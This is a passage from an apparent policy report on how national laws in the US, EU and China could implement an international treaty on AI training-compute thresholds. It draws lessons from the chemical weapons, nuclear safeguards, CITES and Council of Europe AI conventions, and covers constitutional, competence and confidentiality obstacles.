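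A treaty statute could require every developer above the compute threshold to report and still help small developers by charging them no fees, giving them a simpler form and having officials help with the compute estimate.

### Could national laws use the treaty's thresholds?

The most direct fix is to lower the reporting threshold in national law to the treaty's lowest, 10^22 FLOP. The European Commission first proposed 10^22 as the threshold for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and raised it to 10^23 after a public consultation, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes. The Commission explained that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. A treaty statute would have to cover them, so officials would be dealing with hundreds of developers that have no compliance staff, and many of the training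 runs would be harmless.

Separate thresholds for declarations and licences would reduce that work. A state might require a short declaration above 10^23 FLOP and a licence above 10^25. On the mid-2025 counts, at least 324 known models would have needed a declaration and about 33 a licence, spread over several years. The EU could adopt this arrangement fairly easily because it already uses both numbers. The arrangement would suit a treaty that allowed frontier training under supervision, as Scholefield and colleagues propose, but would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who require approval for everything above 10^22 FLOP.

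A capability test would catch some models that a compute test misses. ESM3, a biology model that can design proteins, used about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it for its capabilities or impact. The Commission could do the same for a distilled model, or one that relies heavily on inference compute. The Commission's research centre has studied other criteria, including how widely people use a model, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

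Because these tests can only be run on a trained model, they can supplement a compute threshold but not replace it. A treaty could use compute to decide who needs permission to train, then use capability tests to decide which smaller models need attention before release.

All these options depend on developers reporting honest figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no existing threshold regime has an independent technical way to check reported compute or to confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders, in a November 2026 open letter, to build the capacity to verify companies' compute figures. A lower threshold would make verification harder, since small runs are easier to hide.

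### Who can change the numbers, and how fast

| Number | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's thresholds | The head of the international body, then the Executive Council | Immediately in an emergency, for 30 days unless the Council agrees to more |
| EU, 10^25 | The Commission, by delegated act | At least several months |
| EU, 10^23 | The Commission, by changing its guidelines | About three months in 2025 |
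| US states, 10^26 and $500 million | Each state's legislature | However long a new law takes |
| South Korea, 10^26 | The government, by amending the decree | Without a vote in parliament |
| China | No number to change | – |

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under a power granted by the statute. For this threshold, Article 97 of the AI Act gives the European Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months.

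Suppose the head of the treaty body lowered the reporting threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP on 1 March 2027 because of a breakthrough in training methods. Without the Council's approval, the change would lapse at the end of the month. If the Commission adopted a matching delegated act on the same day, the act could not normally take effect before June, after an unapproved change had already lapsed. California, New York and Illinois would each need a new statute to match the change.

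A regulator with the legal power to change a threshold quickly may not use it. The European Commission says it must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology makes this necessary. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold is still under review.

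A bigger problem is that domestic regulators and a treaty body would probably want to move their thresholds in opposite directions. As more models pass 10^25 FLOP, that threshold no longer picks out only the most advanced, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* examines a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. It would rise automatically as the largest run grows and keep the number of covered models fairly stable, at a median of 14 to 16.

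The largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the run of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the example above would fall just below it. A domestic office that wants to concentrate on the few most dangerous models might accept that, but Scher and colleagues would not, because they expect algorithms to improve, which would be a reason to lower the limit.

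A state could avoid this conflict by setting two separate thresholds in its law. The threshold for safety frameworks and audits could rise as frontier models grew, while the threshold for reporting training runs matched the treaty's current one. The EU could then relax its systemic-risk rules for models just above 10^25 FLOP and still receive reports of the runs it had to declare.

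## How earlier treaties were fitted to national law

Governments that join a treaty often begin by listing its duties and checking whether their existing law covers each one. Lawyers call this a legislative gap assessment, and the seven tests for AI laws are an example. Treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear safeguards, wildlife trade and AI show what governments have done about the gaps they found and how long they took.

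### Chemical weapons: the treaty came before the American law

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, but each state must make sure that nobody under its jurisdiction uses them for anything else. VERTIC explains that states must therefore regulate and oversee these activities. Article VII also requires states to pass criminal laws.

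The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. The amounts below are per year.

| Chemicals | Example | State must declare a plant above | OPCW can make routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams, for most permitted uses | The same level |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration level |
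| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for some groups | 200 tonnes |

By early November, a state must also declare what its Schedule 2 plants expect to make in the following year. If a plant later plans additional work, the state must declare it at least five days before the work starts. The OPCW receives these plans but doesn't approve them, so this part of the convention resembles a treaty that requires states to declare training runs in advance more than one that requires a licence for each run.

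The United States had some relevant law when it joined. Companies already reported chemical production to the Environmental Protection Agency and needed licences to export many ingredients of chemical weapons. But neither system was designed to collect declarations for an international body or to admit its inspectors. Filling that gap took almost three years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 April 1997 | The United States ratifies the convention, which takes effect four days later |
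| 29 May 1997 | First declarations due at the OPCW |
| 21 October 1998 | President Bill Clinton signs the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act |
| 30 December 1999 | The Commerce Department publishes the regulations |
| 30 March 2000 | Companies' first declarations due at the Commerce Department |

The US government declared its own weapons on time, since it needed no new law to do so. Its declaration for private industry was already 34 months late when the companies' forms came due. Part of the delay arose because Congress had attached an earlier version of the act to an unrelated bill imposing sanctions on suppliers of Iran's missile programme, and President Clinton vetoed the combined bill in June 1998. After the act passed, officials took another 14 months to write the regulations. Meanwhile, inspectors were visiting chemical companies in other countries but not in the United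 States.

The act also makes two exceptions that are not in the convention. It lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

Britain, by contrast, passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, a year before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The government must still report to Parliament every year on how the act is working. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers declarations, inspections and licensing, all of which one national authority handles.

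Progress across the whole membership has been steady but slow. In 2003, about a third of members reported laws covering all the key areas. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists 130 of 193 members with complete legislation as of July 2025, up from 118 in 2021, and another 36 with partial legislation. At the recent rate of three states a year, the remaining 63 would not all have complete laws until about 2046. All but one of the members have designated a national authority, but this is a much smaller step than passing complete legislation, so a treaty body shouldn't take a long list of contact points as evidence that members have the necessary laws.

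Even these figures depend on governments' own reports. Only 136 states answered the OPCW's request for an update in 2025, and it generally left the status of the others unchanged. Some governments reported less complete laws than in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping.

### Nuclear safeguards: reaching firms that held no nuclear material

States can choose to add the Additional Protocol to their safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's members approved the model text in 1997, after inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Older agreements concentrate on nuclear material, such as uranium and plutonium, and many states already licensed the companies that held it. A state could meet most of its reporting duties under them by passing on what these companies told its nuclear regulator.

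Article 2 of the protocol extends the declarations to activities that may involve no nuclear material. These include making parts for enrichment centrifuges, some research on the nuclear fuel cycle, and exports of specialised equipment. States must also describe every building on a nuclear site and their plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect.

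A workshop that made centrifuge rotors might never have needed a nuclear licence, so the regulator might have had no right to question it. Governments therefore needed new powers to demand information from such firms and to bring in inspectors, usually at 24 hours' notice. An AI treaty would create a similar problem, because a company training a large model usually has no licence for that work and may never have dealt with a regulator about it.

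The protocol requires a state to declare research that it funds, authorises or controls. If a private laboratory works independently on enrichment without using nuclear material, however, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to supply the information. An AI treaty that copied this wording would be easy to fit to national law but weakest on the private research it was mainly meant to cover.

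The United States signed its protocol in June 1998. The Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006, and the Commerce Department published regulations in October 2008. The protocol took effect in January 2009, more than ten years after signature.

This ten-year delay was much longer than the one over chemical weapons, but the United States was not in breach because it had put its law in place before the protocol became binding. However, the agency received no declarations under the protocol during those years. Other states have avoided the question by not signing. Brazil, which enriches uranium, has long declined to sign, and other countries cannot legally compel it to because the protocol is optional.

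### Wildlife trade: grading each country's law

CITES, the convention on international trade in endangered species, took effect in 1975. It is the closest of these four treaties to a licensing system. An exporter of a protected animal or plant needs a permit from the national Management Authority, which checks that the specimen was legally obtained. If the species is on either of the treaty's two main lists, a Scientific Authority must also advise that the export will not threaten the species' survival. For the most endangered species, the importer needs a permit too.

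Many countries already had laws on hunting, forestry or customs, but these did not necessarily cover trade in foreign species or let officials seize illegal goods. The CITES secretariat therefore runs the National Legislation Project, which it began in the early 1990s. It asks whether a country's law gives the government the power to do four things:

- designate a Management Authority and a Scientific Authority
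- prohibit trade that violates the convention
- penalise that trade
- confiscate specimens that people have illegally traded or possessed

A law that meets all four requirements goes into Category 1, a law that meets one to three into Category 2, and a law that meets none into Category 3, as CITES (2025) defines them. New members have eight years before the secretariat grades them. CITES's *National laws for the implementation of the Convention* (2025) gives the totals for December 2024:

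| Category | Parties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 47 | 25.5% |
| 3 | 20 | 10.8% |
| Joined recently, not yet graded | 1 | 0.5% |

At least two more countries have since reached Category 1. The Outdoor Wire (2026) reported Zambia's promotion in April 2026, and the Philippine fisheries bureau (BFAR) announced the Philippines' promotion that July in *PH attains top CITES status reinforces wildlife trade* (2026). The Philippines joined CITES in 1981 (GSP Hub, *GSP convention compliance database on Philippines*, 2026), so reaching Category 1 took it about 45 years.

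The notes on individual countries are more useful than the totals because they show how much the missing pieces differed. Belize, Sudan and Kenya were all outside Category 1. Belize needed only to appoint its Scientific Authority officially and tell the secretariat, which it could perhaps do with a letter. Sudan was drafting regulations to supplement a 1986 wildlife law. Kenya had decided to repeal its existing law and write a new one, which required an act of parliament.

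If a country makes no progress, the Standing Committee, which oversees compliance, can warn it and then recommend that other members suspend commercial trade with it in the listed species. The suspension takes effect after 60 days unless the country adopts adequate measures or takes "significant and substantive steps" towards them. In November 2023 the committee agreed to suspend trade with Congo, Comoros and Dominica. Congo sent a draft law before the end of the month, revised it three times on the secretariat's advice and stayed in contact afterwards. Comoros sent a draft in January but then stopped communicating. The suspension took effect only for Dominica, which later sent a draft that showed no progress.

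The CITES committee agreed to suspend trade with Mongolia in 2022 and considered doing so again in 2023, but each time Mongolia stopped the suspension by sending an update. CITES suspects that these reports "only aimed at avoiding" the penalty. Trade with Djibouti and Somalia has been suspended since 2004, yet neither country had an adequate law at the end of 2024.

### The AI treaty that the EU matched to its own law

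The EU has decided that it can carry out the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI through its existing laws. The convention requires its members to ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The EU signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 5 September 2024. The European Commission proposed joining fully in June 2025, in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The European Parliament agreed in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The member states' governments gave final approval on 21 April. The EU then ratified the convention at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council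 of Europe AI convention*.

The convention enters into force about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, so EU ratification alone would not be enough. Because the EU plans to join in place of its 27 members, those three would probably have to come from non-EU countries, such as Britain or Norway. The EU's decision in April gave no date for entry into force.

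*Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) provides in Article 3 that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other existing EU law. The EU reasoned that the convention and the Act largely cover the same parties and impose the same requirements. Both also exclude national security. The other laws listed in the decision include those on data protection, discrimination, political advertising and defective products. The EU added no new duties for developers, but it attached two declarations, one on territory and one on private companies.

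This is a precedent for using the AI Act to carry out a treaty, but the two texts were unusually easy to match. European officials negotiated them over the same period, and lawmakers adopted the Act within weeks of the convention. The convention also gives its members wide discretion over how to deal with private companies. A treaty that required permission before training would add a requirement that the EU's lawmakers had left out of the Act.

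In its declaration on companies, the EU promises to apply the convention to those "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. The declaration has the same limit as the Act, because it doesn't mention companies that only develop AI systems there. This may matter little for a human rights treaty, since an unused model has few effects on anyone's rights, but it would be a serious omission in a treaty on training runs.

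It is too early to say whether the EU's law fits the convention in practice. The EU assessed its own law, and no outside body comparable to the CITES secretariat had graded it when the EU joined. The members' conference will be able to recommend how to interpret the convention, so disagreements may appear later. The decision says that the EU should assess any future AI agreement on that agreement's own features, which leaves open who would join it and how.

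### What got governments to act

A published checklist seems to help most when it is specific enough for a minister to see what to do next. The OPCW's members adopted a new one in 2013 because they considered the old criteria obsolete and ineffective. It has seven items for every member: definitions, controls on chemicals and their transfer, prohibitions, penalties, rules for offences committed abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a national authority. States with declarable plants need additional measures.

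A law can pass the checklist without fitting the treaty. None of the seven items concerns inspectors' access, so a country could pass with exceptions like the American ones. The grades can also be too coarse. If the CITES method were applied to the seven AI tests, with partly met tests counted as failures, the EU, the three US states and China would all fall into the lowest category, even though the EU can examine a model's code and weights and California cannot. An AI treaty body would do better to publish a result for each duty, with the national clause that meets it.

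The OPCW and CITES both offer model laws so that governments don't have to draft their own from scratch. Fitting a model law into an existing legal system can still be difficult. The OPCW found that some countries put their chemical weapons offences in a general criminal code that has no room for the convention's long definitions. One solution is a clause giving treaty terms the same meaning in national law as in the treaty. For AI, such a clause could cover "training run" and the method of counting FLOP, so that the national and international totals agree.

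Several countries also relied on experts to review their draft laws. The clearest example is Congo, which revised its draft three times in a few months. The OPCW reviews draft laws on request, pairs experienced national authorities with newer ones, and invites senior decision-makers to learn why a bill matters. An AI treaty body would need lawyers as well as engineers for this work.

Deadlines alone have a poor record of getting laws passed. The chemical weapons treaty's 30-day deadline did not get Congress to pass one. CITES's 60-day deadline worked better in Congo because the country faced a real risk of losing trade, but Mongolia met the deadline without passing a law. An AI treaty could avoid some of these problems by letting a state join only once its statute and regulations were in force, much as the United States did with the Additional Protocol. That could delay the treaty for years,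 so members would probably want interim commitments.

A nil declaration is a formal report that there is nothing to declare. Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to declare whether it owned chemical weapons, even if the answer was no. Under the Additional Protocol, states likewise report when they have nothing to declare under a heading, instead of leaving the heading out. The OPCW's count of national laws shows why this is useful. It groups together 27 states that either have no legislation or have not reported any, and only nine of them answered its latest request, so the count does not show how many countries lack a law.

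A nil declaration would require an AI treaty member with no large training runs to say so, and an official to take responsibility for the answer. To answer honestly, the official would need to ask data centres and universities what they were running, and would soon discover whether the law obliged them to reply. The form would be a light burden for a small country, but it would not reveal a run that a developer had hidden.

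As for sanctions, Tunisia, Sierra Leone and Zambia reached Category 1 after formal CITES warnings, which suggests that pressure can help. But only two of the 17 countries on the committee's priority list, Botswana and Laos, reached it between November 2023 and December 2024, and the secretariat also credits legal advice and donors' money. A trade suspension works only on a country that wants the trade. The equivalent for AI might be restrictions on buying advanced chips, which would hurt a country with AI ambitions but be much harder to use against one that makes its own chips.

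### How far the comparison holds

Officials can weigh a parrot or a drum of chemicals, seize it, or stop it at a border. Under CITES, customs officers in the importing country can check the exporter's permit, so a shipment can still be stopped when one country's law is weak. A training run crosses no border while it is under way, so if the country where it takes place fails to regulate it, no second government has a chance to check the paperwork. The finished model is a file that the developer can copy anywhere.

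Governments already regulated many of the activities that the older treaties covered. Nuclear operators had licences, hunters and traders often had permits, and chemical plants usually had environmental or safety inspectors. Governments could therefore add treaty duties to existing oversight. For training runs they would have to set up that oversight first, so the centrifuge workshops under the Additional Protocol are a closer parallel than the nuclear power stations.

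The contrast is weaker for hardware, because chips have serial numbers and large data centres need buildings, power connections and often planning permission. The chip register in the agreement by Scher and colleagues could therefore use much of the design of chemical and nuclear declarations, but the agreement's training licence could use less of it. Inspectors at a chemical plant can take a sample and identify its contents, whereas inspectors at a data centre would have to work out what a set of chips had been calculating.

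The two industries also have different interests. Chemical manufacturers did not want to sell nerve gas, and their main American trade association supported the convention. A ban on large training runs would stop AI companies from making their most valuable products, which would give them a strong reason to lobby against the implementing law. The United States was slow to implement the chemical convention even with industry support, so implementing a ban on training runs may take longer.

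Four cases are also too few to show what causes governments to legislate. These four are well documented partly because their secretariats are active, and treaties that nobody monitors may have done worse. Several things also often changed at once. For example, more states passed chemical weapons laws after the OPCW adopted an action plan in 2003, but in 2004 the UN Security Council ordered all states to pass laws against the spread of such weapons, so the increase can't be attributed to the action plan alone.

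The earlier treaties show that governments can collect declarations from private firms, including firms that no regulator had supervised, and issue permits under international criteria. They also show that long delays happen even in a country with plenty of lawyers and officials. For an AI treaty, the average delay across 190 members would matter less than the delay in the few countries where companies train the largest models. The United States, which along with China is the most important of these countries, needed almost three years for one of the earlier treaties and more than ten for another. Developers could plan and complete several generations of models in either period.

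## Who has the legal power to take on the duty

The United States declared its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention almost three years late because Congress had not passed the necessary law. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. (The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts most of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.) Article 46 makes a narrow exception for a government that plainly lacked the constitutional power to conclude the treaty. The exception does not cover a government that had the power to join but cannot carry out its obligations, so a government should find out before joining who can pass the necessary law and whether the courts would uphold it.

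### Why US states cannot join and Washington should not lean on their laws

The US Constitution forbids states to enter into "any Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation". They can make lesser arrangements with foreign governments, though some of these arrangements need Congress's consent. California linked its carbon market to Quebec's, and in 2020 a federal judge rejected the Trump administration's claim that this was a forbidden treaty. California could perhaps make a similar arrangement to exchange safety information with a foreign AI institute, but it could not accept a binding limit on training.

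The US federal government could in principle count state laws as its own compliance with the treaty. It has done something similar with an international convention on child support. Congress made federal funding conditional on the states adopting a uniform law, and the United States ratified the convention in 2016 after every state had done so.

Only three states have frontier AI laws, and none of them requires reports on training runs. The federal government would also have little control over what those states did next. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme, so Congress could not make California's emergency office process treaty reports. Congress also could not simply forbid California to repeal S.B. 53, because in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from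 authorising sports betting, including by repealing their own bans.

New York repealed its ban on unreasonably risky AI releases days after the ban took effect. If the United States had relied on such a ban to meet a treaty duty, it would have been in breach on the day of the repeal, because international law treats a state government's acts as the country's own.

Even a cooperative state might lack the means to take on the duty. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that serious AI regulation will almost certainly fall to the federal government, which has far more expertise and is the only body that can realistically handle high-stakes national security work.

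### Pre-emption as of December 2026

Congress could also override the state laws itself through pre-emption, which rests on the constitutional rule that federal law prevails over state law. A moratorium, by contrast, only pauses the states' authority and need not put a federal standard in its place (Center for American Progress, 2025).

By early December 2026, Congress had done neither for frontier AI. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) reports that the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill on 1 July 2025. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments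 on a statement that federal rules already displace some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override such laws. Courts have not settled the question in Colorado, because the state rewrote its AI law before any judge ruled on the lawsuits against it.

The main attempt in Congress has become narrower over time:

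- **June 2026:** A draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said it would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws. Bullock thought a court would probably read the clause more widely, since no earlier pre-emption statute used that phrase.
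- **July 2026:** Their FRONTIER Act limited pre-emption to three subjects: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented it as a uniform national standard.
- **November 2026:** Trahan's revised version would override only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force.

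By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The June draft would have been the most troublesome for a treaty. It defined development to include training, so it could have blocked a state law requiring reports of training runs. Its own transparency rules closely followed California's, which don't require such reports. The November version would let a state keep a stricter rule.

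A treaty statute could displace state laws without mentioning them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. Congress should therefore specify which state reporting duties remain in force.

### What Congress can do and the president cannot

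Three Supreme Court cases mark out the federal government's power to carry out a treaty.

*Missouri v. Holland* (1920) arose from a treaty with Britain to protect birds that migrate between the United States and Canada. Congress passed a law restricting hunting to carry out the treaty, and Missouri objected that the Constitution left such regulation to the states. Lower courts had struck down a similar law passed before the treaty. The Supreme Court upheld the new law, holding that Congress may pass the laws needed to carry out a valid treaty.

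In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act against a Pennsylvania woman who spread chemicals on another woman's car, mailbox and doorknob, causing a minor burn. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly extended the act to ordinary local crimes. The Court left *Missouri v. Holland* in place, although three justices favoured tighter limits on federal power under treaties.

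*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned Mexican prisoners whom American police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. The International Court of Justice held that the United States must review their cases, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court ruled that the judgment did not bind American courts without a statute and that the president could not make it binding on his own. Texas executed José Medellín, although the United States still had the duty to review his case.

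Congress could license training runs under a treaty, but a president could not impose licensing on companies just by signing the treaty. Congress might not need the treaty power, because it can regulate interstate commerce, and large training runs use chips and electricity bought on national markets. After *Bond*, Congress should state explicitly that the statute covers university projects and models that nobody intends to sell.

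Ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The president could instead ask both houses to approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities, which the implementing statute would need anyway.

Existing statutes are a poor basis for a licensing system. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that such a system needs new legislation, partly because courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. The order that ended public access to Anthropic's Fable model shows the risk of relying on existing law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet restricted all foreign nationals. It is also doubtful that access counts as an export, because a person who sends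 Fable a question never receives its weights or code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes this argument. Officials would have an even weaker legal basis for stopping a training run that transferred nothing outside the developer's facilities.

### Would a training licence violate free speech?

A company that failed to get a licence could sue under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Signing a treaty would not defeat the claim, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

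The company would argue that software is speech and that a licence is a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. It could cite *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed an export licence to publish his encryption program. The courts treated source code as protected expression, but the case ended without a binding precedent. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) makes a broad case for protection and criticises one of the first judges to rule on the question, who doubted that words strung together by a language model are speech.

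Mark and Scher distinguish training algorithms from model weights. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. It probably doesn't protect model weights, because they are long lists of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody uses them to express an idea to another person.

Even if a court disagreed about the weights, it could uphold a licence that had the right safeguards. Mark and Scher list clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify each refusal. A rule that targets what a model may say would need a compelling reason and a narrow design, while a content-neutral rule would face a lower standard. Mark and Scher think officials could meet even the higher standard in some cases. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful negotiation to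 designated terrorist groups without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

This reasoning favours a licence based on compute, because the size of a training run is unrelated to what the model will output. But it raises problems for the agreement by Scher and colleagues, under which inspectors would also check training code, the part most likely to be protected, against a list of approved techniques. A Chinese inspector could also refuse an American company's training run, with no fixed deadline and no appeal to an American judge. Congress could make each refusal a federal decision that courts can review, but a judge might then order officials to allow a run that the treaty forbids.

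An outright ban is legally riskier than a licence, and restrictions on research papers are riskier still. To stop a publication, the government generally has to show that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher found one case in which a court blocked the publication of sensitive nuclear research, a 1979 magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

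Scher also co-wrote the draft agreement, so he is not a neutral judge of whether courts would accept licensing. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents the analysis as a starting point.

Reporting duties are easier to defend, but they can still be challenged. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged A.B. 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) reports that a judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but applied a stricter test than courts have traditionally used for factual disclosures. xAI appealed. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments on contested issues. A training run's start date and expected compute are facts, and a company would report them to an office, not the public. A treaty that required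 only declarations should therefore face the weakest objection.

### When the EU can act alone

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it alone may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or change their scope. The AI Act contains such rules for general-purpose models, so the EU could probably join a treaty on notifying and evaluating commercial models without its member states, as it did with the Council of Europe's AI convention.

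Military training runs would change this. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Council of Europe's convention avoided the problem by leaving out national security. A treaty that covered a defence ministry's models would almost certainly have to be a mixed agreement, which both the Union and its member states join, each under its own procedures.

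That can be slow. The Additional Protocol on nuclear safeguards for the EU's states without nuclear weapons was signed in September 1998 but did not take effect until the end of April 2004, because all of those states had to complete their procedures first. An AI treaty could let the Union's part apply provisionally in the meantime, but military runs would probably have to wait for national approval.

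The EU may also lack the power to license training that never leads to a product. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to improve the internal market. In 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a tobacco advertising ban based on the same power, because much of the ban did little to help trade between member states. The Commission could argue that 27 different training licences would divide the market for AI, but a company training a model only for its own use would reply that it sells nothing. The EU could settle the question before joining a treaty by asking the Court for a binding opinion on the planned agreement.

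### China's shorter path

China's State Council, or cabinet, negotiates treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones, including any that conflict with existing statutes. It can also pass most kinds of law, so it could approve the treaty and the implementing statute together. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute, so a company could not block the licensing requirement with a constitutional lawsuit.

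The existing AI rules would not be enough because they rank too low. Statutes outrank State Council regulations, which outrank rules made by ministries and bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Interim Measures on generative AI are at the lowest of these levels, and under the Administrative Licensing Law of 2003, rules at that level cannot create a new licence. This may be why Article 23 of the Interim Measures leaves permits to other laws and regulations, and why approval for chatbots rests on the CAC's practice.

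China would therefore need at least a State Council regulation to license training. It used one for the Chemical Weapons Convention, issuing rules on controlled chemicals in December 1995, a year before the Standing Committee approved ratification. A regulation would be quicker to adopt than a statute, though the government could change it more easily.

### Military, security and research models

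Existing laws leave out many of the government and university training runs that the agreement by Scher and colleagues would cover. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (paragraph 3), models developed and used solely for scientific research (paragraph 6), and research and development before a model reaches the market (paragraph 8). The US state laws exempt federal activity and, in New York, academic research. China's rules don't cover military and laboratory models that are not offered to the public in mainland China.

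California could not extend its law to military AI by deleting its exemptions, because states cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not punish a postal worker for driving a mail truck without a state licence. California would have no more power to require a licence for a Pentagon training run.

National leaders could close much of this gap without a new statute. A US president can order the armed forces and federal laboratories to report their runs and wait for approval, although the next president could cancel the order. In China, the Central Military Commission makes rules for the armed forces and has issued regulations jointly with the State Council, including 2023 rules on drone flights. Each EU member would have to instruct its own defence ministry.

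Universities and private laboratories would still need a statute, because such orders bind only the government's own staff.

Governments may negotiate to keep their military exemptions. The American version of the Additional Protocol lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance. An AI treaty with the same clause would exempt the American training runs that China would probably worry about most, and China could demand a matching exemption.

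### Permission to send reports abroad

An official who receives a company's training plans usually has a duty to keep them secret. The laws differ in who else may see such information:

| Law | Information covered | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Trade secrets, source code and other confidential material | Foreign regulators under a suitable confidentiality arrangement |
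| California and Illinois | Incident reports | State bodies and the federal government |
| New York | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | "Other governmental entities" as well |
| US Trade Secrets Act | Companies' confidential business information held by federal officials | Only those to whom the law authorises disclosure |
| China's Interim Measures, Article 19 | State secrets, commercial secrets and personal information | No foreign or international recipient named |

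The EU clause comes closest to what a treaty needs. It would let the Commission share a notification with an American or Chinese regulator that had agreed to keep it confidential, but it does not mention international organisations. A treaty concluded by the Union binds its institutions, so a clear duty in the treaty might be enough to let the Commission share notifications with such an organisation, though amending Article 78 would leave less room for a lawsuit.

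US federal officials would need clear authority to share company information, because the Trade Secrets Act makes unauthorised disclosure a crime. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act offers a model. It exempts most company information from public records requests, but provides for disclosing that information to the OPCW and other member states as the convention requires. An AI statute could copy both provisions, naming as recipients the treaty body and, under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the Chinese government.

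China would need a similar exception to Article 19, and perhaps one for companies too. Its 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether a treaty inspector would count as either. Chinese companies would want that settled before showing their training code to an American inspector.

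## Countries without a frontier AI statute

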